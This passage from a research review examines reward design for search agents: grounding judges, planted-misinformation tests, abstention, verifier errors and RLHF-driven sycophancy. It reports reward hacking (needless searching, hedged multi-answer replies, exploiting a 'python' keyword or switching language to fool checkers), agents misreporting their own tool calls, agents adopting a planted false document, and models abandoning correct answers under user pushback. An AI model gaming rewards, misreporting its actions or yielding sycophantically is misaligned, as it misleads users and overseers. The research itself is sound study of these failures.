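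| Use of the sources | the sources agree but the answer overstates them, or they conflict and the answer says only that "sources differ" | 5 |
| Weighing | it prefers an old blog post to the official inspection record | 6 |

The independence check depends on the original source of each page's support for the claim, which Zhao and colleagues call its evidence root. The two news sites share a root. A report by a journalist who attended the opening would add a second root, because the journalist gathered the evidence separately. Almost every real answer would have passed a simpler check that counted different websites as independent.

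The fifth check depends on whether the sources agree. If they do, the answer must add nothing to the sources, so it can't claim that the bridge opened to cars in 1945 if the pages mention only pedestrians. An answer that passes gets a 7 without going through the sixth check. If the sources conflict, the answer must attribute each year to its source before the judge applies the sixth check. The agent can pass that check by choosing the more authoritative or more recent source and explaining why, or by explaining why the evidence doesn't settle the question.

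A judge used in training has to run on little compute, because it scores every rollout. Training the judge also requires examples of every kind of failure, but only two of the 256 audited answers failed at the sixth check. The team started from real questions and search results, added documents that repeated or contradicted the others where necessary, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen check. At first, a rule that looked for short texts with standard dates and no web-page clutter found 90.5% of the added documents without a false alarm. A judge could have learned to detect these documents instead of real conflicts. The team changed their formatting to match the surrounding pages, and the rule then found none of them.

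After training on these examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave exactly the right label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3%. The best untrained model, with 80 times as many parameters, reached 86.6% but wrote about six times as much text per judgement.

### Training on grounding alone

Zhao and colleagues then used the small judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{label} - 1}{6}$$

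so an answer without a valid citation earns 0, one whose sources share a single origin earns 1/3, and one that passes every check earns 1. The team fixed the search query and the retrieved documents for each question, and the model wrote only the final answer. The experiment therefore tested how the model uses evidence, and did not train it to search.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in calculating the reward, scored answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps. The table shows how many answers got each label.

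| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one source) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (one origin) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (conflict missed) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 (sources overstated or not attributed) | 53 | 123 |
| 6 (sources badly weighed) | 20 | 33 |
| 7 (all checks passed) | 25 | 50 |
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

The share of answers with labels from 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues say that the improvement goes beyond adding citations in the right format, but most of it comes from answers that now cite at least two sources. The number of such answers rose from 284 to 488, while their mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. If that mean had stayed at 4.16, the overall mean would still have risen to about 4.02, which accounts for 87% of the total gain. The sources also became somewhat more independent, as the share of these answers that relied on a single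 origin fell from 43% to 35%.

Some of the missing citations may have been a formatting problem. In a separate test of the smaller Qwen3-4B, 74 of 256 chains of thought included a plan to cite sources, but the model wrote a citation in only eight of those 74 cases.

A model can also raise its label by making its evidence look better than it is. The paper proposes testing for this with questions whose supporting documents all share one origin. No truthful answer to such a question can score above 3, so a higher label means either that the judge made a mistake or that the model has learned to present copies as independent confirmation. The paper gives no result for this test, so it is unclear how much of the gain is inflated. Scoring with a different model helps, but Gemini used the same six-check procedure as the small judge and could make some of the same mistakes.

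The labels also measure grounding (support in the retrieved documents), not truth. If two independent newspapers made the same mistake about the bridge, an answer repeating it could earn the full reward. The first check requires at least one factual claim with a citation, so a plain "I don't know" earns 0, the same as an invented year without a source. An answer that correctly relies on a single official record earns only 1/6. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the labels alongside a check of the answer itself.

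### One plausible false document

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests how adding a single misleading document to a searchable collection affects deep research agents, which are search agents for questions that require combining many sources. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but two separate sets of records, including certificates, delivery schedules and arrival times, both lead to Brindle Components. The added document is a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

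The table shows how often four agents found the right answer with and without the false document. The last column shows how often each agent switched to the planted answer, counting only tasks it got right without the document.

| | Right without it | Right with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
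| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

The agents could still have found the true records. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one in all 100 tasks, but its average number of searches per task fell from 7.1 to 4.5 after the false document was added. It collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks, down from 45. Making the false document look like an official audit report had almost no further effect. When the document looked like an anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 54% of the tasks it had previously got right, compared with 84% in the same run when the document looked like a trade review.

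A simple model shows how an otherwise perfect agent can fail this way. Suppose that disproving the false claim takes *m* more searches, and that before each one the agent has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the claim. Its chance of giving the false answer is

$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

With *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 4, this is 76%. A larger search budget doesn't help an agent that has already stopped.

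Stopping early is only part of the problem. In two of the three searches the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer even though it had already retrieved records that disproved it. But when the researchers gave the model all the records at once, so that it didn't have to search, it got 91 of 100 tasks right with the false document included and all 100 without it.

Stronger instructions to check sources recovered part of the loss. In the run used for comparison, GPT-5.4 got 81 tasks right without the false document and 12 with it. With a general instruction to check the answer against the evidence and keep searching, it got 28 right despite the false document. With a warning that summaries may state an answer directly and should be checked against the underlying records, it got 67 right, and with a rule requiring at least two such records before answering, it got 64.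 The last two prompts describe the kind of false document the agent will encounter, so the result for the general instruction better indicates how much prompting would help with unfamiliar misinformation.

*DRNOISE* tests prompts, not training. A grounding reward such as Zhao and colleagues' might help with some of these failures, since an answer based on the trade review alone would fail the second check. But its judge reads only the documents the agent retrieved, so it can't detect the conflict if the agent stops searching before it finds the records.

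### Learning when to stop searching

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduces SeekBench, which evaluates the individual steps of an agent's search. It scores whether the agent's reasoning is based on its evidence, whether it recovers from poor search results, and whether it answers when the evidence justifies an answer. Across 28,493 searches, agents trained with reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weak at reasoning from it, and their accuracy scores did not reveal this difference.

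Agents built on more recent models also stop too soon. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had agents based on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 update the documentation of software projects. In 33.1% of the 1,267 updates they audited, the agent missed decisive evidence in the project's files and filled the gap with plausible assumptions.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained an agent to recognise such gaps. Their method, SARL, adds a review to the training loop. After the agent answers, the same model rereads the search in a fresh context, lists what the question requires and judges whether the evidence covers it. If something is missing, the training program returns the review to the agent, which searches further and answers again. The reward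 is

$$R = r_{\text{final}} \times 0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5 \times r_{\text{assess}}$$

where *r*_final is the reward for the final answer and *n* is the number of reviews. A correct answer therefore earns less if the agent needed several reviews to reach it, which encourages thorough searching from the start.

The other term, *r*_assess, depends on how the answer changed. It is 1 if a wrong answer became right or a right one stayed right, −0.1 if a wrong answer stayed wrong, and −2 if a right answer became wrong. Because correcting an error earns no more than keeping a right answer, this term gives the agent no reason to start with a wrong answer on purpose. After training, the agent works without the reviews.

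Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several methods on the same 45,000 questions, allowing up to 32 turns per search. ASearcher, the strongest of the other methods on average, uses the same basic loop as Search-R1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the ten test sets and the average over all ten. Questions in NaturalQuestions usually need one search, those in the next three sets need several, and those in BrowseComp-Plus need long searches.

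| | NaturalQuestions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 6.8 | 34.2 |
| ASearcher | 51.5 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 34.5 |
| SARL | 50.8 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 42.9 |

The gains were largest on questions that need several searches. By the end of training, the SARL agent ran more than six different queries per question on average, and more of the documents it retrieved were relevant. One question depended on identifying the oldest Catholic university. The Search-R1 agent treated the University of Pennsylvania as Catholic and stopped searching, while the SARL agent continued and found Villanova.

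Without the penalty for repeated reviews and the reward for useful ones, SARL's performance peaked partway through training and then fell sharply. SARL's advantage may come partly from more stable training. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO fell from 52.3% correct at step 100 to 44.4% at step 300, while SARL rose from 51.2% to 54.3%. The final gap is 9.9 points, but the gap between the best checkpoints of each run is only 2 points.

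These scores count correct answers but do not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. SARL also gives no reward for "I don't know", so an agent that recognises its evidence is incomplete still has an incentive to guess once it runs out of searches.

A search agent can recognise that information is missing and still guess, as a case reported by Liu and colleagues shows. They compared two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained with ordinary GRPO and the other with their method, BAPO, which rewards abstention in groups without a correct answer. Both were asked a question about the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas*, and the search results contained nothing relevant. The GRPO version identified the missing information and searched for it, then named Ralph Pappier without evidence. The BAPO version replied "I don't know". AWA-RL also addresses the incentive to guess, by setting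 a separate abstention reward for each question.

### Training agents to score their search results

An agent that searches long enough must still decide which results to use. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that answer questions about images, such as how long a photographed bird's eggs take to hatch. The agent must identify the bird, then search for the hatching time. When they analysed an existing agent of this kind, almost 45% of its search results were irrelevant. Even when its query was suitable and the results contained the necessary evidence, it answered wrongly more than 28% of the time.

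Their method, SVRL, has the agent mark each search result as useful (1) or not (0) before continuing. During training, GPT-5 sees the same results along with the correct answer and produces its own marks. The agent's reward is higher the more closely its marks agree with GPT-5's. After training, the agent scores its results without help from GPT-5. The full reward has the form

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,C\,S + \alpha F$$

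where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *F* rewards correct formatting and α sets its weight. *S* multiplies four factors: agreement about the results, agreement about which queries are worth running, the number of different usable queries, and whether the search was necessary. If the model could already answer the question without searching, a search cuts *S* to a tenth.

Multiplying by *C* gives the agent no reward for good marks when its answer is wrong. Sathish and colleagues found that adding the terms instead was easier to exploit, since the agent could collect partial credit for incorrect answers. The drawback of multiplying is that the agent learns nothing about judging its sources from a group with no correct answer.

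They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 questions from the FVQA dataset. The table shows each version's accuracy on other FVQA questions and how often it searched.

| | Correct | Searched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 56.4% | 80.3% |
| Query agreement only | 57.7% | 97.6% |
| Language model judges correctness in training | 58.1% | 36.7% |
| Penalty for unnecessary searches | 59.9% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 filters queries and results during the test | 60.6% | 80.3% |
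| Full method | 64.2% | 61.2% |

The full method was more accurate than having GPT-5 filter the results during the test, and used fewer searches. Part of the gain over the baseline may come from a change to the training algorithm, because the SVRL versions no longer divide advantages by the standard deviation.

Two of the partial versions led to reward hacking. With a reward for query agreement but no penalty for unnecessary searches, the agent searched on nearly every question to collect that reward. When a language model judged the answers, the agent began to write longer, hedged responses that sometimes offered several answers. Gao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in KARL. Sathish and colleagues therefore required an exact match with the reference answer during training, although this can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

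SVRL trains the agent to recognise relevant results, not to compare their sources. GPT-5 marks a result as useful if it helps reach the known answer, so three copies of one press release could all count as useful.

### Reporting tool calls truthfully

An agent can also make false statements about its own actions. It might say that it checked the city archive when it never did, or report five search results when the tool returned three. Comparing sources doesn't prevent this, since an agent can cite two independent newspapers correctly and still invent the visit to the archive. It can also report truthfully that it opened three pages but fail to notice that they are copies. The RLCR model's claim about a website it could not visit was a false statement about its own actions, and inventing missing tools is a related failure.

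Records of the agent's tool calls are the best evidence for checking such statements. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools creates a receipt for every call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts from the output, along with codes that identify the exact input and output. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one. A checker then compares the model's response with the receipts. If an assistant says "Alice sent you five emails" but the receipt lists three, the checker flags the number.

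The system also distinguishes what a tool returned from what the model inferred. For example, "Alice sent three emails" can match a receipt exactly, whereas "Alice seems worried" is an inference. The model labels its own claims, and the checker treats unlabeled responses as unsupported. Depending on the model, 85–92% of responses included the labels.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages. Two thirds of the responses contained an inserted error. The checker caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts, but only 78.4% of citations to pages the agent had never opened. It raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Errors in real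 use may also be subtler than the inserted ones.

A receipt records what a tool returned but can't show whether it was true. If *DRNOISE*'s trade review were in the search results, an agent that quoted it accurately would pass the check. The check takes less than 15 milliseconds per response, far less than a language-model judge needs. Basu used it only on finished responses. Training programs for search agents already run every tool call, so a developer could use the same records to penalise agents for misreporting tool results during training.

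## Rewards for ambiguous, disputed and unanswerable questions

Most of the rewards described so far compare an answer with a key, a stored answer that the designers treat as the only correct one. If the question or the key is faulty, a model may often fail to match the key and so appear not to know the answer. Suppose a training question asks who designed a town's museum, and the key says "Berg". The table shows the best response in five situations and what happens when a correctness-only reward relies on this key.

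| Situation | Best response | Effect of the key |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | "I don't know" | Abstaining earns 0, the same as a wrong name |
| The question has several readings: Berg designed the art museum and Lund the maritime museum | Answer for each museum, or ask which one the user means | "Lund" and a request for clarification both earn 0 |
| Several answers are valid: Berg and Lund designed the museum together | Name both | "Berg" earns 1 and "Lund" earns 0 |
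| Sources disagree: the city archive credits Berg, and Lund's biographer credits Lund | Report both claims and say which has better support | "Berg" earns 1 without any mention of the dispute |
| No answer exists: the town never built the museum | Say so | An invented designer earns 1 |

A penalty for errors can make this worse. Suppose three people designed the museum together and the model names each of them a third of the time, but the answer key lists only one of them. With the ternary reward (1 for a match, 0 for abstaining, −1 for an error), answering earns −1/3 on average. Training then teaches the model to abstain, even though every answer it gives is valid.

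### Finding the missing answers

In *A2SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) added alternative correct answers to the answer keys of existing question sets before training a search agent on them. One question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The original key lists Warner Music Group, but the singer, Rodney Crowell, also recorded for a label owned by Sony.

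They had five search agents attempt each of 49,938 questions 16 times. They discarded duplicates and answers that matched the answer key. If an agent never found the key's answer to a question, they discarded all its answers to that question, since it probably couldn't solve it. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI then judged whether the documents retrieved in each remaining attempt supported its answer, and the team kept answers that at least three of the models accepted. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of 100 sampled answers that the models had accepted. The procedure found additional answers to 19% of all the questions, and to 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several searches.

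The procedure can't correct a wrong answer key. If an agent gives the true answer in all 16 attempts, none of them matches the key and the procedure discards them all. The judges also see only one search at a time, so they can't tell whether two different answers are both valid or come from sources that contradict each other. One question asks who called the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy one of the greatest thinkers. The key names George Sarton, who was writing about Avicenna, and the procedure added Oliver Leaman, who was writing about Mulla Sadra. The extended key accepts both names, although they rest on different opinions about who was most influential.

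The trained agent may list several answers. If at least one matches the key, the reward is

$$R = 1 - 0.4\,(1 - F_1), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{answers given} + \text{answers in the key}}$$

The agent earns 0.1 if none of its answers matches the key, the same as it would for "I don't know". When the key contains two answers, giving both earns 1 and giving one earns 0.87. But when the key contains only one, giving it alongside a wrong answer also earns 0.87. Hedging with a second candidate therefore raises the expected reward if that candidate is more than about 17% as likely to be right as the first, even when the agent knows that only one can be right.

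The table compares this training with training on the same questions using their original answer keys. The middle columns are averages over four test sets of multi-step questions, where each question still has one answer in its key. In AmbigQA, human annotators listed an average of 2.1 answers per question.

| | F1 | Response includes the key's answer | F1 on AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, original keys | 35.8 | 35.8% | 38.2 |
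| 3B model, extended keys | 43.1 | 44.9% | 43.1 |
| 7B model, original keys | 44.4 | 44.4% | 44.6 |
| 7B model, extended keys | 48.4 | 51.2% | 48.1 |

Hedging probably explains some of the gain, because F1 gives partial credit for a list that contains one right answer. When the original-key models had three attempts at each question instead of one, their F1 rose to 37.7 and 46.0. Those scores were still well below those of the extended-key models, which averaged only 1.23 and 1.51 answers per question.

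### Stating the reading behind each answer

A list of answers is more useful if the user can see why they differ. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pair each answer with the interpretation of the request it assumes. Asked for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

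If the answer key contains several answers, the reward is recall, the share of them that the model found. If it contains only one, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that match it. Either reward alone would be easy to exploit. A model rewarded only for recall could list every reading it can think of, because extra answers aren't penalized. If precision were the only reward, the model could give its safest answer and ignore the other readings.

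Combining the rewards works because the model doesn't know which one applies and must judge whether the question is ambiguous. Suppose it is sure of one answer and considering a second. Giving both earns 1 if the question has two answers and 0.5 if it has one, while giving only the first earns 0.5 if the question has two answers and 1 if it has one. Giving both therefore earns more on average if the question is more than 50% likely to be ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would do best by always listing several answers.

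This may explain the model's weak precision on clear questions about text passages. The table shows how often each version found every answer to an ambiguous question and what share of its answers to clear questions were right.

| | Text: all answers found | Text: precision | Databases: all answers found | Databases: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
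| Supervised training | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving extra interpretations of a question is better than silently committing to the wrong one. That holds if the interpretations are plausible, but the model sometimes wrote only "The question is ambiguous" and answered "Unknown", which some of the answer keys used in training had accepted. The better results on databases may partly reflect a more reliable reward, since a program can run two queries and compare the results, while the reward for text answers depends on word overlap.

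### Listing candidates with confidence

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response. In the simpler version, each valid answer earns a point and wrong answers carry no penalty. When a question has only one valid answer, at least two of the three must be wrong, and the reader has no indication of which ones.

The other version adds a confidence *q* to each answer and extends the RLCR reward:

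$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with probability *p* of being valid, stated with honest confidence, adds *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/3 to the expected reward. This is never negative and rises with *p*, so the model has no reason to give wrong answers on purpose.

The table compares three separate attempts by an RLCR model with one response from the model trained to list three answers.

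| | Correct answers found per question | First answer correct | Calibration error of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, passages removed | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

On diagnosis, the list covered more of the plausible conditions, but someone who read only the first would have been worse off. On HotpotQA, calibration suffered because the model's confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Training didn't correct this, possibly because each confidence carries only a third of the weight it has in RLCR.

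### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, studied questions about photographs, such as whether a driver may use the left lane when the photo doesn't show which country it is. In their system, one model decides whether to ask, another writes the question and a third answers. They trained the second with GRPO and a reward that adds up five parts:

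- 0.5 for a question of under 50 words, or −0.5 otherwise
- up to 0.3 for words associated with the missing information
- up to 0.3 for not repeating the original question
- up to 1 for similarity to a reference question
- 0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer, or −0.3 if it doesn't

The last part rewards any change in the system's answer, whether or not it is an improvement. A question that leads the system from a right answer to a wrong one earns 0.5, while one that confirms a correct guess loses 0.3. Lee and colleagues' SARL avoids this problem by penalising changes from right to wrong.

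Training nevertheless produced better questions. In a small human evaluation, questions from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 out of 1 for resolving the ambiguity, compared with 0.50 before training and 0.71 after supervised training alone. On ClearVQA, which was not in the training data, the full system's accuracy rose from 8% to 35%. It was still poor at deciding when to ask, with 53% accuracy on a test where about half the questions needed clarification. GPT-4o played the user and made up plausible replies from the image, so its replies may not have matched the circumstances that the reference answers assumed.

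A misunderstanding wastes more time when an agent spends half an hour researching a report. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question the user before the research begins. They removed details from 50 research tasks and gave those details to a simulated user as hidden preferences, along with others taken from the rubrics for grading the reports. The reward is twice the similarity between the model's question and the closest relevant preference, plus 1 if the question asks only one thing. During training with the simulated user, a penalty replaces the similarity score if the model repeats itself. A repeated question that asks only one thing scores −3 the first time and −7 the second. Without the penalties, the share of questions that matched a hidden preference fell from 36% to 13%.

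With OpenAI's research agent, the trained model's questions raised the average report score from 36.6 to 44.9, compared with 40.3 for the agent's built-in questions. This probably overstates the benefit, because some of the hidden preferences came from the grading rubrics, which revealed to the agent what the graders wanted. On a benchmark with real user profiles, the trained model's lead over the built-in questions was small (6.10 against 5.99 for personalisation). The model also asked a fixed number of questions, nine in the main tests, so it did not learn when a request was already clear.

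### Explaining why a question has no answer

A question can have a clear meaning and still be unanswerable. *Abstain-R1* gives the example of a maths problem that asks for *x*² + *y* but gives no information about *y*. Song and colleagues gave a plain "I don't know" the full reward on such problems. In *Abstain-R1*, it earns 0.3, and the model earns another 0.7 if a small verifier judges that the model's explanation of what is missing matches a reference explanation. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

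The −1 discourages the model from refusing everything, but it also makes "I don't know" the worst possible response to an answerable question that is too hard for the model. A model with no chance of solving a problem still gains by abstaining only if the problem is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 77% likely if the model can't explain what is missing. This reward therefore teaches a model to recognise faulty questions but doesn't remove its incentive to guess when it lacks knowledge.

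The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The full method starts with supervised training on examples written by DeepSeek-V3.

| | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No supervised stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
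| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The reward for explanations added only five percentage points to the share of unanswerable questions explained correctly, and the supervised stage contributed much more. The paper describes performance on answerable questions as preserved, which is true relative to the untrained model, but accuracy was ten points higher when the training left out unanswerable questions. The reference explanations can also have the same problem as a single answer key, since a question may have more than one fault and the verifier accepts only the one in the reference.

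### Outdated keys and disputed matters

An answer key can also become outdated. If a key from 2018 names the prime minister of that year, an agent that finds the current one earns 0, while an agent that relies on old training data earns 1. Training would then teach the agent to distrust recent documents. Zhang, Niu and colleagues avoided this conflict by having their agent search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but this gives the agent no practice at noticing that a document is out of date. Developers could add a date to each question, recheck keys before training, or use rewards that need no answer key.

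Updating the answer key doesn't help when experts disagree. If a language model judges the answers instead and favours one side, it may reject an answer that reports the dispute fairly, and training then passes the judge's view on to the model being trained. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that nine leading models made such similar mistakes as judges that they amounted to about two independent votes.

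A better judge also can't make up for bad criteria. In one medical study in the review, a model trained with a strong judge and a rubric still lost to the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts when judges compared the answers without the rubric. A rubric that requires the single best treatment where doctors disagree would mislead even a perfect judge. It is safer to reward an answer for attributing each position to its source, as Zhao and colleagues do when documents conflict. A judge can check this without deciding who is right, although someone still has to decide which positions are serious enough to include.

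### How verifier errors move the break-even point

Even an undisputed, up-to-date key fails if the verifier rejects correct answers. In the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues used, a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, so answering earns *p* − *t* on average. If the verifier marks 10% of correct answers wrong, answering earns only 0.9*p* − *t*, and the break-even point rises from *t* to *t*/0.9. More generally, if the verifier rejects a fraction *f* of correct answers and accepts a fraction *g* of wrong ones, the model should answer when

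$$p > \frac{t - g}{1 - f - g}$$

| Intended break-even point | 10% of correct answers rejected | 10% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 75% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| 85% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 88.9% |

With an intended threshold of 90%, a 10% rejection rate means that answering never beats abstaining, even when the model is certain.

The same error affects other rewards. A model trained with RLCR would learn to state 90% confidence in answers that are certain to be right. A model that is right half the time would appear to be right 45% of the time, so *TIAR*'s adjustment of 1 − 2*p* would give it an extra push of 0.1 toward abstaining.

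Error rates of this size are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard maths test and accepted no wrong ones. On general science questions, such checkers accepted only 35–58% of correct answers. At 58%, the confidence a model needs before answering rises from an intended 50% to 86%. If the checker accepts fewer than half of correct answers, the model should never answer. This supports the explanation that a faulty rule made Wei and colleagues' model abstain on 96% of questions. Language models used as verifiers often accept wrong answers. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the maths test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which would lower the threshold from 50% to 33% and encourage guessing.

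A developer who knows the error rates can compensate by adjusting *t*. For example, if 10% of correct answers are rejected, setting *t* to 0.45 restores a true threshold of 50%. This works only if the errors are spread evenly over questions and answers, which is rarely the case.

### Which errors do the most damage

Training for correctness alone can tolerate a good deal of random error in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model scored within one percentage point of its clean-reward result when random errors affected up to 20% of rollout groups, and two points lower when they affected 30%. But Gupta and Joshi note that errors in just 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

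This tolerance may not carry over to training that rewards abstention. If a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers at random, the expected reward for every answer shrinks in proportion, so the best answer still earns the most. But the reward for abstaining doesn't shrink, so abstaining becomes the better choice more often.

Wrong answer keys are more harmful when they match the model's own mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a wrong key only if the model can produce that wrong answer. Otherwise, the question merely provides no useful signal. The harm also varies by model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science when up to 70% of the keys were wrong, while a Llama model learned wrong maths answers almost as fast as right ones.

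Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier evidence that training on wrong answer keys does little harm. In a previous study, a model trained on keys that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of the accuracy achieved with correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" keys were right, either because the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. When they removed these keys, a model trained on the rest scored nine points lower than one trained on correct keys on the same maths test.

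Verifier errors are even worse when a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. In another, a checker rejected answers in English and the model switched to Chinese. The ambiguous replies that Gao and colleagues saw in KARL exploited the same kind of weakness.

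Mathematical corrections for known error rates don't help much when the errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang tested several improved training algorithms with half the answer keys wrong, and all did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Correcting the keys helped. Two people checked each of 600 examples from a set of questions paired with database queries, and a third settled disagreements. They found errors in 372 of the examples (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

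## Training a model to keep a correct answer when the user disagrees

A model sometimes gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. Suppose it says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologises and names Sydney. This is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, regardless of the evidence. Teaching the model more facts would not help, because it had already given the correct answer.

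In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 57.8% of their test questions truthfully when the user expressed no view, but only 13.2% when the user challenged its answers. On a second set, where the questions contained the user's mistake, the rate fell from 56.7% to 11.5%.

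### Why preference rewards favour agreement

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model based on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more agreeable. In the idealised version of such training, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, each answer's probability changes according to its reward *r*:

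$$\text{new probability} \;\propto\; \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

Here β measures how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. Suppose every answer endorsing the user's false belief gets a reward Δ higher than every answer correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(βΔ). The same reward bias raises the rate of agreement most when the model already gave both kinds of answer fairly often. If βΔ is 1, a model that agreed half the time will agree 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time.

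In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer. Under weak optimization, the model learns to agree more often if answers that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average than answers that correct the user. Under strong optimization, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even when correcting answers receive higher rewards on average.

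The difference in reward between agreeing answers and corrections comes from comparisons in which raters see one of each. A majority preference for the agreeing answer does not guarantee it a higher reward, because the usual reward model measures differences in reward in log-odds. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections by 60% to 40%, but they prefer the tenth, an excellent correction, to the agreeing answer by 98% to 2%. In log-odds, each win counts for about 0.405, so the nine wins add up to about 3.6 and the single loss counts for about −3.9. The corrections therefore receive a slightly higher reward on average than the agreeing answer.

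To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, which imitates stronger training. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

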